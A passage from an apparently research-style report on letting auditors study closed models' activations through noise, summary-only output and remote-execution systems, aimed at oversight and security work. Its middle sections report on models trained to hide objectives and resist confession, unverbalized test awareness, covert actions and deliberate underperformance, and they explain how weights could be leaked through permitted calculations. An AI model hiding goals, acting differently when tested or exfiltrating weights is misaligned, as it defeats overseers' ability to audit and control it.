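In theory, researchers can also defeat fixed noise by making small changes to the prompt. Suppose an activation vector has length 1 and the noise has length 10. The cosine similarity between the noisy vector and the true one is then about 0.1, and repeating the prompt does not improve it. But if a researcher sends 10,000 slightly reworded prompts, each gets new noise, and averaging the results reduces the noise to length 0.1. The average then has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with what the activations for the reworded prompts have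 in common. At 1,000 queries a day, this takes ten days.

A researcher can't reword a stored customer conversation, but can ask for its activations at several layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. If the activations at all 60 layers of a model were nearly identical, averaging them would cut the added noise by a factor of almost eight. The actual reduction would be smaller and have to be measured.

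*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) provides a partial test with varied wording. Each of 60 test firms asked 16 questions that cycled through five templates and always included the same price and cost. When each query used a new secret to disguise the numbers, the attacker recovered more as the questions accumulated. When the whole sequence used one secret, recovery stayed near its single-query level despite the changes in wording, probably because the disguise applied to the price itself rather than the whole prompt. A host can find a price in a sentence, but it has no comparable way to find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular fact.

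A database system called Diffix shows another way that fixed noise can fail. It answered a counting query with the true count plus two noise terms, one computed from the query's wording and the other from the wording and the set of people counted, so repeating a query returned the same noise. Gadotti and Rocher (2019), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used the noise to infer private information about people in the database, because one noise term depended on which people were counted. A host that derives its noise from private activations could create a similar leak.

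Noise that depends on the data is harder to remove by averaging. In the watermarking experiments, noise that depended on the model's internal vectors still worked after more than 50 repeats. For activations, though, noise that changes smoothly from one prompt to the next amounts to a fixed distortion. An attacker who can submit texts could train a decoder on the distorted vectors, much as Bell trained an attacker against the exact type of noise it would later face. None of these studies tested such noise on activations with reworded prompts.

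### Which measurements tolerate noise

Apart from the genre test, the evidence on how noise affects research use comes from calculations. Suppose a probe is trained on separate data, and the host computes the share of private test prompts it classifies correctly. Replacing one of the n prompts changes that share by at most 1/n. The table compares the noise needed for differential privacy at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ with the ordinary sampling error for a probe that is right 75% of the time.

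| Test prompts | Sampling error | Noise on one score | Noise on each of 60 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With 1,000 prompts, the noise added to a single score is smaller than the error the study would have without it. Sixty scores from 200 prompts would be too noisy to be useful. Means and steering directions also remain useful with added noise, but only if they are computed from many more prompts.

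The performance of a probe trained on noisy exported activations is less predictable. In the simplest case, the probe's score follows a normal distribution for each class and the researcher already knows the right direction. Noise along that direction as large as the natural spread of scores would lower an AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.82, and noise three times as large would lower it to 0.66. Learning the direction from noisy data would lower the AUROC further.

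Measuring small causal effects with added noise takes many more prompts. In the 35-model study of evaluation awareness, steering moved behaviour by at most 0.017. If the behavioural measure runs from 0 to 1, replacing one of n prompts can shift the average effect by up to 2/n. With 200 private prompts, the noise would be about 0.106, six times the largest effect in that study. Reducing the noise to a third of that effect would take about 3,700 prompts.

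Single-token circuit tracing, which follows how directions inside a model combine to produce one particular token, is probably the method most disrupted by noise. Researchers have to separate many small contributions within one prompt, and they can't average out the noise across prompts because other prompts may use different circuits. Repeating the same prompt would help only if the host draws fresh noise each time and allows many repeats, but then an attacker could average out the noise too.

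## Experiments on what research survives when only summaries leave

Adding noise makes the numbers that leave a host less precise, while a summary-only rule keeps individual activations from leaving at all. How much research this rule prevents depends on whether a study's result is itself a statistic.

### What researchers said they needed in 2023

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager classified 66 safety papers by the access they had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. Twenty-five of the papers were on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Of these, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, 9 studied open models and 2 mixed several kinds of access. None relied on a commercial interface alone. Seven interviewees, all from universities, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued.

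The interviewees disagreed on whether researchers could study a model's internals without seeing its activations or weights. One thought researchers understood some internal representations well enough to map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing either. Another objected that such a map would reveal much of the architecture, including the number and size of the model's components. A third wanted full code access to the model, and thought an interface might be enough one day but not yet.

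### What each analysis has to return

A **difference of means** subtracts the average activation vector over one set of prompts from the average over another. It is a statistic over many inputs, so the rule allows it as long as the host also prevents differencing attacks. Researchers rarely need to see the vector, because the host can use it to score texts.

An experiment with a **linear probe** needs to return only one score per layer, and Bucknall and Trager noted that researchers can train a probe without seeing the activations. But the researcher then can't see which texts the probe got wrong, and those texts can show that it learned something irrelevant, such as text length. Anthropic needed scores for individual transcripts for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Its probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with a second method, but the team was more confident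 about particular transcripts that both methods flagged.

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. The copied activations can stay on the host, because the researcher needs only the size of the change at each layer and position, averaged over many pairs of prompts. Each position has to play the same role in every pair for the average to make sense, so the prompts must follow a template.

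**Attribution** often uses gradients to estimate how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. Averaging contributions across prompts works for components, which are the same for every prompt, but not for words, because the fifth word of one prompt is unrelated to the fifth word of another. A component that raises an answer's score in half the prompts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average contribution of zero, so the host should also return the average size of the contributions, ignoring sign.

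**Reading intermediate layers as tokens**, also called the logit lens, applies the model's final weight table to activations from an earlier layer to rank the possible next tokens at that point in the computation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave the top-ranked tokens to an auditor trying to discover what a model was hiding. A host could instead count how often each token ranks near the top over many prompts. This should reveal something constant across prompts, such as a secret word, but not information specific to one prompt.

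Researchers work out what a direction in a sparse dictionary represents by reading its **top-activating examples**, the texts that activate it most strongly. An average can't replace these extreme cases. If the texts come from a public collection, the host can return their positions in it, but the summaries-only rule prevents researchers from reading customers' conversations. A language model on the host could read the conversations and return a short label, but the label might repeat private details.

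For steering, the host can keep the direction and return only the change in behaviour. Researchers still need to know when steering breaks the model's output, so the host could also return a count of garbled or odd replies. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview at a strength of 0.1 because that was roughly the highest strength that kept such replies negligible.

**Circuit tracing** explains a single output, so a summary-only rule blocks it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The trace showed that a direction for "ends in 91", which the model had computed while reading the question, outweighed one for "ends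 in 92" from the tool's result. Once researchers know about the two directions, the host could count how often the first outweighs the second over thousands of rigged problems.

**Direct study of weights** looks for structure in the weight tables and may need no inputs. Requiring a minimum number of inputs therefore offers no protection, and every statistic reveals something about the secret weights. A host could release a few numbers per layer, but researchers couldn't see how particular parts connect. One of the 2023 interviewees said interpretability techniques were already based on activations, which would make this a small loss. But Bucknall and Trager listed reading weights as essential for some interpretability projects.

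| Under summary-only output | Analysis | What the host can return | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Difference of means | Scores computed with the vector, or the vector itself | Very little |
| Survives | Linear probes | Accuracy at each layer | The texts the probe got wrong |
| Survives | Activation patching | Average change in output by layer and position | Freely worded prompts |
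| Survives | Steering | Rates of each behaviour | Individual steered replies |
| Survives with a change in method | Attribution | Average contribution of each component | Word-by-word explanation of one reply |
| Survives with a change in method | Reading intermediate layers as tokens | Counts of top-ranked tokens over many prompts | Information specific to one prompt |
| Survives with a change in method | Top-activating examples | Positions in a public text collection | Examples from private conversations |
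| Ruled out | Circuit tracing | Counts that test an already known circuit | Discovery of the circuit |
| Ruled out | Direct study of weights | A few numbers per layer | How the parts connect |

The table assumes that the host applies the summary-only rule strictly. If the researcher wrote the prompts, there may be no private text to protect, and the host could limit the volume of outgoing data instead. Ten top-ranked tokens contain about 170 bits, compared with 160,000 for the activation vector behind them in the earlier example. The strict rule blocks both, although only the vector is large enough to matter much to a developer worried about theft.

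### Why exploratory work suffers most

To request a summary, a researcher has to know what to measure. Investigations often start with one strange transcript and no clear hypothesis.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study, both trained further. One copy turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. The text referred to a Russian-speaking user even at points in the prompt before the mention of vodka, the first plausible clue. This suggested a fault in the training data. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

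Under a summary-only rule, the team would have had to ask how strongly the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before anyone had thought of the question. Once they had the idea, a summary was enough to check it, in this case a count of references to each language in the descriptions for five transcripts.

The descriptions don't qualify as summaries, because each one describes a single activation vector. Each has fewer than 500 tokens, or at most about 8,500 bits, roughly a nineteenth the size of the vector in the earlier example. But the second copy can rebuild the vector from its description well enough to account for 60% to 80% of the variation between vectors, and the descriptions sometimes quote the prompt word for word. A host that released descriptions of activations from customers' conversations would be releasing private text.

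A host can still support some exploration. For example, it could return the 50 dictionary directions whose average activation differs most between two sets of prompts, so the researcher wouldn't have to name a direction in advance. A researcher with a single odd transcript would first have to edit its prompt to make the two sets.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of editing. Given an unexpected behaviour, their AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, each editing the prompt and sampling new replies. One investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. These experiments need only the model's replies, so researchers can use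 them to form a hypothesis before requesting any internal statistics.

### The 2025 auditing game and its successors

Several experiments compare auditors who have internal tools with auditors who don't. None imposed a summary-only rule, but they are still relevant, because if full internal access adds little to an audit, restricting that access to summaries can't make that audit much worse.

For Anthropic's auditing game of 2025, researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional paper listing 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score replies during training. The preferences ranged from putting chocolate in recipes to not recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. Four human teams that didn't know the objective then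 tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

This result provides little evidence about the value of internal access alone, because earlier success on this model depended on access to its training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Such games are also hard to repeat, since nobody can play again after learning the answer.

AI agents can repeat a game as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of parallel conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. In the paper's version of the hidden-objective game, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the synthetic documents. The autoencoder may therefore have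 helped mostly by letting agents search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with tools trained only on generic data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the objective without any access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help reliably. This is the best evidence in these experiments that reading activations can reveal what other methods miss. But the autoencoder starts from the audited model's own weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to build and host it. The choice of layer also mattered. The hidden objective appeared in the output of an autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint, but not in the output of those trained two thirds of the way through. A researcher who requested one summary from the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model had no hidden objective.

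### Benchmarks that compare black-box and internal tools

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. Prefilling, which forces the trained model's reply to begin with words such as "My secret is", worked best in all three settings. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less.

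*AuditBench* tests a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each set-up.

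| Extra tool | Internal access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

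Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On those models, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confession, internal tools reduced success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

In some cases, though, an internal tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with prefilling using a helper model. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder showed directions for competitive programming, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and coding problems.

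A stronger auditor might use such clues better, and implanted behaviours may differ from those that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues addressed both concerns by studying natural behaviours and using Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor. The model received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations (sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations) did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

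Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an intervention could come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The tools that only read activations usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Steering and patching do test causal links, and a summary-only rule allows both methods.

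The most successful black-box tools also return only text. Commercial interfaces don't always offer prefilling, continuation of raw text or generation of the user's message, but a developer could provide them to auditors without releasing any activations. Prefilling can draw out replies the model would otherwise refuse to give, so the developer would still need to vet the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

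### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI argue in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators need access to activations and steering because models may recognise that they are being tested. Their main example is Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unverbalized test awareness in 6.5% of cases and verbalized awareness in 0.8%.

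Anthropic's system card supports the general finding. Anthropic used the text-writing half of a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at the start of its turns in automated audits, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. It found no sign of awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly unverbalized. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, breaks the 7.6% into 6.5% unverbalized only, 0.8% verbalized only and 0.3% both. Apollo Research's 0.8% therefore leaves out the turns with both kinds. Including them, the model verbalized awareness in 1.1% of turns, and unverbalized awareness was about six times as common, rather than eight times. The ambiguous turns add more uncertainty, because counting them all as aware would raise the total from 7.6% to 17%.

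The method found test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic warned that false alarms might be more common in higher-stakes conversations, which most resemble its audits. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5 again reports significant rates of test awareness that the model doesn't always put into words.

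Anthropic also tested whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, by steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from three related concepts, including being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with users' attempts at misuse. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Apollo Research cites a larger effect from its work with OpenAI. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's written reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. That experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations.

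Apollo Research asks developers to provide activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect test awareness. It also asks for steerable versions of a model when the developer uses steering in its own tests. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers before release, so it would benefit from this access.

A host could meet much of this request under a summary-only rule, because the awareness rates are percentages over thousands of turns and the steering results are average scores. But evaluators couldn't read the underlying transcripts and descriptions, so they would have to trust the developer's descriptions and grading. They could depend less on the developer by writing their own contrasting prompts and having the host compute a steering direction from them.

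## Systems that run researchers' code next to the model or data

Under a summary-only rule, a researcher's analysis has to run where the activations are. The host therefore needs a system that accepts the analysis, runs it beside the model and controls what it returns. Existing systems differ mainly in how much freedom they give the researcher.

| What the researcher submits | Example | How the host keeps control | What it costs the researcher |
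|---|---|---|---|
| A choice from a fixed menu of measurements | DataSHIELD, for health data | Every function on the menu returns only a summary | Any analysis the designers did not foresee |
| A graph of permitted operations | NNsight, as its designers described it in 2024 | Software can inspect every operation before it runs | Little, if the list of operations is long |
| Any code, subject to human review | PySyft, for model evaluations; OpenSAFELY, for health records | People read the code, the results or both | Waiting for a reviewer |

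### How an experiment travels through NNsight and NDIF

NNsight is a free software tool for reading and changing a model's internals. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs NNsight experiments on large models that researchers can't host themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

The researcher first writes an experiment in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and replaces three of the numbers computed in layer 16 with 10. This makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

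Before running anything, NNsight records the researcher's steps as an intervention graph, a diagram of operations and the values that flow between them. Some connections read values from the model's computation, and others write changed values back into it. The graph can't contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on anything the model computes as a result of that edit.

NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The largest models are spread over many processors, and each processor receives the whole graph and applies it to its share of the weights. When the run ends, NDIF returns the values the researcher marked for saving.

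The researcher may mark almost any value to be saved. NNsight covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, so a graph can compute gradients, alter weights for one run or train a probe. In the introductory example for the current nnsight client, the saved values include one layer's activations for every token of the prompt. Another example saves a gradient.

NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, so returning raw activations is harmless. The service is meant to lower the cost of research rather than protect secrets. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, which scored below 40% on the MMLU knowledge exam. They state that their system gives no access to closed models, though they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt it. NDIF is therefore evidence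 that researchers can work remotely on a model's internals, but it doesn't show that a host can allow this without leaking a closed model.

### Speed, bandwidth and current restrictions

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples. On a single local machine, NNsight took about as long as three other tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, all four took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds.

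One test compared local runs with runs on the remote service NDIF, using models of 125 million to 66 billion weights. The time to load a model on the researcher's own cluster grew almost in proportion to its size, while NDIF already had the model loaded. Sending the request to NDIF over the network added a roughly constant delay. The remote run was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

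The comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers, matters more for security because it shows that keeping activations on the server can also make experiments faster. The two systems performed about equally for ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster for patching. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer, wait for the edit and receive them back. NDIF can make the edit and compute the final measure on the server, then return only that measure.

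In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF director David Bau (2024) suggested that hosts of closed models limit outgoing bandwidth, since researchers could do their legitimate work inside a service that runs their code, with very small downloads. Stealing a very large model would then take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years, and a watchful host would notice.

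The Petals test ran over a network carrying about 60 MB per second, fast enough to steal the 144 GB compressed copy from the earlier example in 40 minutes. To make the theft take a year, the host would have to cap all users' combined downloads at about 400 MB a day, or fewer than 20,000 activation vectors. That is ample for probe scores but far too little for researchers who want to train a sparse dictionary on their own machines.

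The host of a closed model would also have to change how experiments begin. To submit a request to NDIF, a researcher downloads a version of the model that contains its structure but not its weights. This is convenient for open models, and NDIF uses the download to check that the model's provider has granted the researcher access. If the model were closed, the download would reveal its number of layers and its width before any experiment had run.

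NDIF's protections in 2024 mostly kept users from interfering with each other. Users work on a copy of the parameters, so nobody can damage the shared model, but using a copy does not protect the parameters from theft.

According to its documentation, version 0.1.3 of the NDIF server, released in 2026, has no authentication by default. It treats a request as trusted unless the request specifies otherwise, and runs the researcher's code in the same process as the model, next to the weights. Code from untrusted requests can run in a separate process only if the operator has installed the version that does this, and the documentation calls this "process separation, not a security boundary". The developers tell operators to turn on authentication before anyone else can reach the server. These defaults are for people who run their own server and don't describe the settings of the public service.

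These descriptions also suggest that the system now runs submitted Python code more directly than the 2024 design, which sent only a graph. The contents list of NNsight's documentation includes a list of Python modules permitted in remote runs, which would be a looser control than a list of tensor operations. According to *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for a separate probing tool called lmprobe, NDIF accepts only users based in the United States. That rule limits who may use the service but not what an approved user can take away.

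*eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same architecture. It accepts NNsight requests and processes them in the order they arrive.

### What a list of operations can guarantee

Before NDIF, Anthropic's researchers used an internal system called Garçon, which let them attach any code to a model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that this made it unsafe for users to share a model, so each needed a separate copy. A graph of tensor operations avoids the problem because it can only do calculations and cannot open files, contact other computers or read other users' jobs.

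However, a researcher can leak weights using only permitted calculations. A graph can read a table of weights and save it with two ordinary operations. A host could forbid that graph, but a researcher could still add the weights to a harmless result, or hide them in its last few digits, using only addition and multiplication. Shortening the list of permitted operations doesn't help much, because a list short enough to prevent this would be too short for research.

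The advantage of a graph is that the host's software can trace each saved value back to the activations and operations that produced it. The host could then reject any graph in which an activation reaches a saved value without first passing through an approved averaging step. The same check is much harder with arbitrary Python code, since the program may decide what to do only while it runs. NDIF doesn't apply such a rule and has no reason to, but the host of a closed model could add one without changing how researchers write experiments.

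### Approval by both sides in PySyft

PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, instead leaves decisions to people. It is meant for cases where two organisations each hold something secret, such as a developer with a closed model and an evaluator with unpublished test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the workflow they used in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

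Each organisation first publishes a mock version of its secret, with the same format and interface but invented contents. A researcher from either organisation then develops an evaluation against the mock versions, using any code and any outside packages.

The researcher then submits the code with input, output and runtime policies, which set out how and under what circumstances the code may use the real model and data. Staff at both organisations read the code and policies separately, without seeing each other's secrets. If the job will run in an enclave, they can also check its attestation. Both organisations must approve the job.

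After approval, the two secrets travel over encrypted connections to where the job runs. The system runs the approved code, releases the result only to the people named in the policies, and deletes what remains. Both sides can inspect a shared log of every action in the project.

Code review protects against different things than NNsight's graph does. Reviewers can ask why a program needs the weights at all, which can't be checked with a list of operations. But they have to understand the program and any packages it imports, and a large package may contain more code than anyone will read. The pilot was an easy case for reviewers because it used GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. Trask and colleagues proposed hiding it in future work, and suggested using NNsight's deferred execution to do so.

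### Code that reviewers cannot read

Joint review doesn't work when the code itself must stay secret. A developer's software for running its model may contain trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for each side to approve code with parts blacked out.

One approach relies on the argument that any secret program can be broken down into functions too basic to be secret, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each side submits its code with the sensitive parts redacted, and a tool called syft-restrict verifies that the redacted parts call only functions from an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data over a network. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and relies on the tool to check the rest.

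If only the evaluator receives the result, the method protects the test questions better than the model weights. The allow-list is enough to stop the developer's hidden code from leaking the questions, because that code has no channel back to the developer. The evaluator's hidden code, however, could call only permitted functions and still encode weights in the scores the evaluator receives. A developer should therefore insist on reading the code that produces the output, or fix the format and length of the result in advance.

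When Google DeepMind used the method to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its software for running the model relied on proprietary functions that are not in any open library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the partners could not inspect or allow-list all of the code. AVERI, which ran the test, knew this and accepted the arrangement. Each such exception means relying on trust for part of what the software was meant to guarantee.

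### Approved release functions

A host can also leave the researcher's code alone and control when data becomes visible. *INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes such a system for people who fine-tune models or analyse data that belongs to someone else. Enclaves usually rule out interactive work, because the attestation covers only the software present at the start, and typing new commands changes what runs.

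*INTCC* divides the enclave into two parts. The researcher writes ordinary Python in one part, and the other holds the private data and does all the computing. The researcher works with stand-ins for the data, each with a random identifier that reveals nothing about the data behind it. If the researcher's code averages a table, for example, the protected part computes the average and returns another identifier.

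Every piece of data in the protected part carries one of five labels.

| Label | What has to happen before release |
|---|---|
| High | Raw data, strictly isolated |
| Transformation | Someone's identity or other details need masking |
| Aggregation | Values need averaging with others |
| Noise | The average needs random noise |
| Low | Nothing; the researcher may see it |

The result of any calculation takes the strictest label among its inputs, so combining a public number with a raw record produces a result as restricted as the raw record. Only functions in a pre-audited register can lower a label. One such function adds differentially private noise to a value and changes its label from "noise" to "low". The researcher sees the contents of data labelled "low" and only identifiers for everything else.

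The system also logs each operation and uses a cryptographic proof to show an auditor that the logged operations followed the rules, without revealing the log. This would appeal to an evaluator that doesn't want the developer to see its methods.

Bing and colleagues compared their system with ordinary computing in an enclave, so their figures exclude the enclave's own overhead. Fine-tuning models with 7 to 8 billion weights took less than 1% longer on 10,000 examples and about 4.5% longer on 1,000 examples. Data analysis took 6% to 17% longer, depending on the software. The proof took about nine seconds per job, which is negligible for a training run but noticeable for someone who wants an audited answer every minute.

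In simulated attacks, the system blocked every attempt to print private data, write it to a file or send it over the internet. It also added noise to exported gradients, which prevented an attacker from reconstructing the training text. Bing and colleagues chose these attacks themselves and did not test leaking data through an approved function. The system doesn't address covert channels such as timing.

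The system's safety depends heavily on its approved functions, such as the text anonymiser. On 5,000 samples, the anonymiser found 95.6% of the sensitive items. It left about one in 23 in text that the system would then have treated as safe, and it missed 14% of references to times. If a host let researchers read customer conversations anonymised with this error rate, it would leak private details every day.

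The averaged outputs did better. Bing and colleagues queried the text lengths in a private collection of 2,000 articles to choose a length limit for training. The noisy estimate of the 90th percentile was 1,556 tokens and the true value was 1,539, so either would have led to the same setting.

The scheme protects private data in *INTCC*, but applying it to a closed model's weights raises a new problem because everything the model computes depends on them. Labeling the weights "high" makes every activation, probe score and generated sentence "high" too, so nothing can leave without an approved function, while labeling them "low" leaves them unprotected. The labels are useful for private text that passes through the model, but to protect the weights, the host still has to limit the volume of outgoing data. It also needs a running privacy budget, because the labels follow each value separately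 and don't record how many values a researcher has already collected.

### The record from health data and official statistics

Health researchers have worked with such systems for longer than AI researchers have. DataSHIELD, which dates from 2010, lets them analyse records that stay at the hospitals or studies that collected them. A researcher calls functions in R, a statistical programming language. Some functions create a new object on the data holder's server and return nothing. Others return a summary, such as a mean, a table or a fitted regression, after checking it against limits that the data holder sets. By default, recent versions block table cells with only one or two people in them and regressions with too many parameters for the number of records.

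The fixed menu didn't prevent reconstruction. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth et al., 2023) showed that means and covariances were enough to recover private records. A covariance measures how much two columns of data rise and fall together. If a private column has n entries and the researcher can place columns of known numbers next to it, each covariance gives one linear equation in the n unknown entries. As with averages over varied subsets, enough equations reveal every entry. A minimum count wouldn't catch this, because every answer covers all n people.

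The same weakness could appear in research on activations, because a difference of means between two groups of prompts is a scaled covariance between the activations and the researcher's labels. Suppose a host holds 200 private prompts, lets the researcher label them freely and returns the direction for each labelling. The researcher can then recover all 200 activation vectors from 199 well-chosen labellings and the overall mean. The host can prevent this by fixing the labels in advance, or by keeping the directions and returning only scores.

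OpenSAFELY gives researchers more freedom and relies on people to check the results. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners built it in 2020 to study Covid-19 using family doctors' patient records in England. Researchers write programs and test them on dummy data, which has the same columns as the real records but invented values. The programs then run inside the data centres that already hold the records, and the researchers never browse individual patients' data. Before any result leaves, two trained checkers look for anything that could identify someone. Researchers normally remove very small counts and round the others.

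The arrangement has supported large-scale research. A 2020 *Nature* study by Williamson and colleagues covered more than 17 million adults and 10,926 deaths related to Covid-19.

OpenSAFELY publishes a log of every job, so outsiders can see who ran what. Public logs discourage researchers from running many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. For closed models, a public log would also reveal an evaluator's tests to the developer. An AI host could publish each job's size and purpose but withhold the prompts until the evaluator stops using them.

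Output checkers review one set of results at a time, so they can miss what several sets reveal in combination. Statisticians at the US Census Bureau tried to rebuild individual records from the Bureau's published 2010 census tables, each of which had gone through its usual protections. The rebuilt records exactly matched the real ones on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population. By linking the rebuilt records to commercial data, the statisticians correctly identified about 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2021 that random guessing would produce many of the same matches, so the size of the failure is in dispute. The Bureau considered the problem serious enough to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

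Checkers in health research can trust that a count of 100 patients describes 100 different people, because researchers can't invent patients. Checkers of AI research would lack this assurance, because researchers can write their own prompts and could use a hundred near-copies of one sentence. A checker who sees only the final number can't detect this, so someone also has to look at the inputs, or software has to measure how much they differ.

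The checkers would also be looking for a different sort of leak. A trained checker can spot a small count in a health table but can't see data hidden in the digits of a probe score, so the host has to rely on automatic rounding there. Human reviewers are more useful for questions that software can't settle, such as whether a study's stated purpose explains the data it requests.

### What review does to exploratory work

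In PySyft's 2024 pilot, agreeing on and running one very small job took about half an hour with everyone on the same call, and the computing took just over a minute of that. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, well ahead of hardware speed.

A half-hour meeting between staff at both organisations is a small burden for one final test of a finished model, but exploratory work needs many runs, and each depends on the last. If a team needs 30 rounds to work out why a model behaves oddly, the meetings take 15 hours. If results wait two working days for a checker, the same 30 rounds take 12 weeks. The team will respond by asking for more in each round, which makes the requests harder to review and releases more data than a careful sequence of small requests would.

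Dummy data and mock models let a team find programming errors before anyone reviews the code. But they can't reveal anything surprising, because their makers didn't include the patterns the team hopes to find. A mock model, for example, has no hidden objective, and its activations don't respond to signs that it is being tested.

An open-weight model is a better substitute, and NNsight makes it convenient because the same experiment can run locally or remotely with little change to the code. Developing an analysis on an open-weight model saves reviewers' time and privacy budget. Methods carry over to the closed model better than findings do, because directions, useful layers and circuits differ between models and researchers have to look for them again in the closed one.

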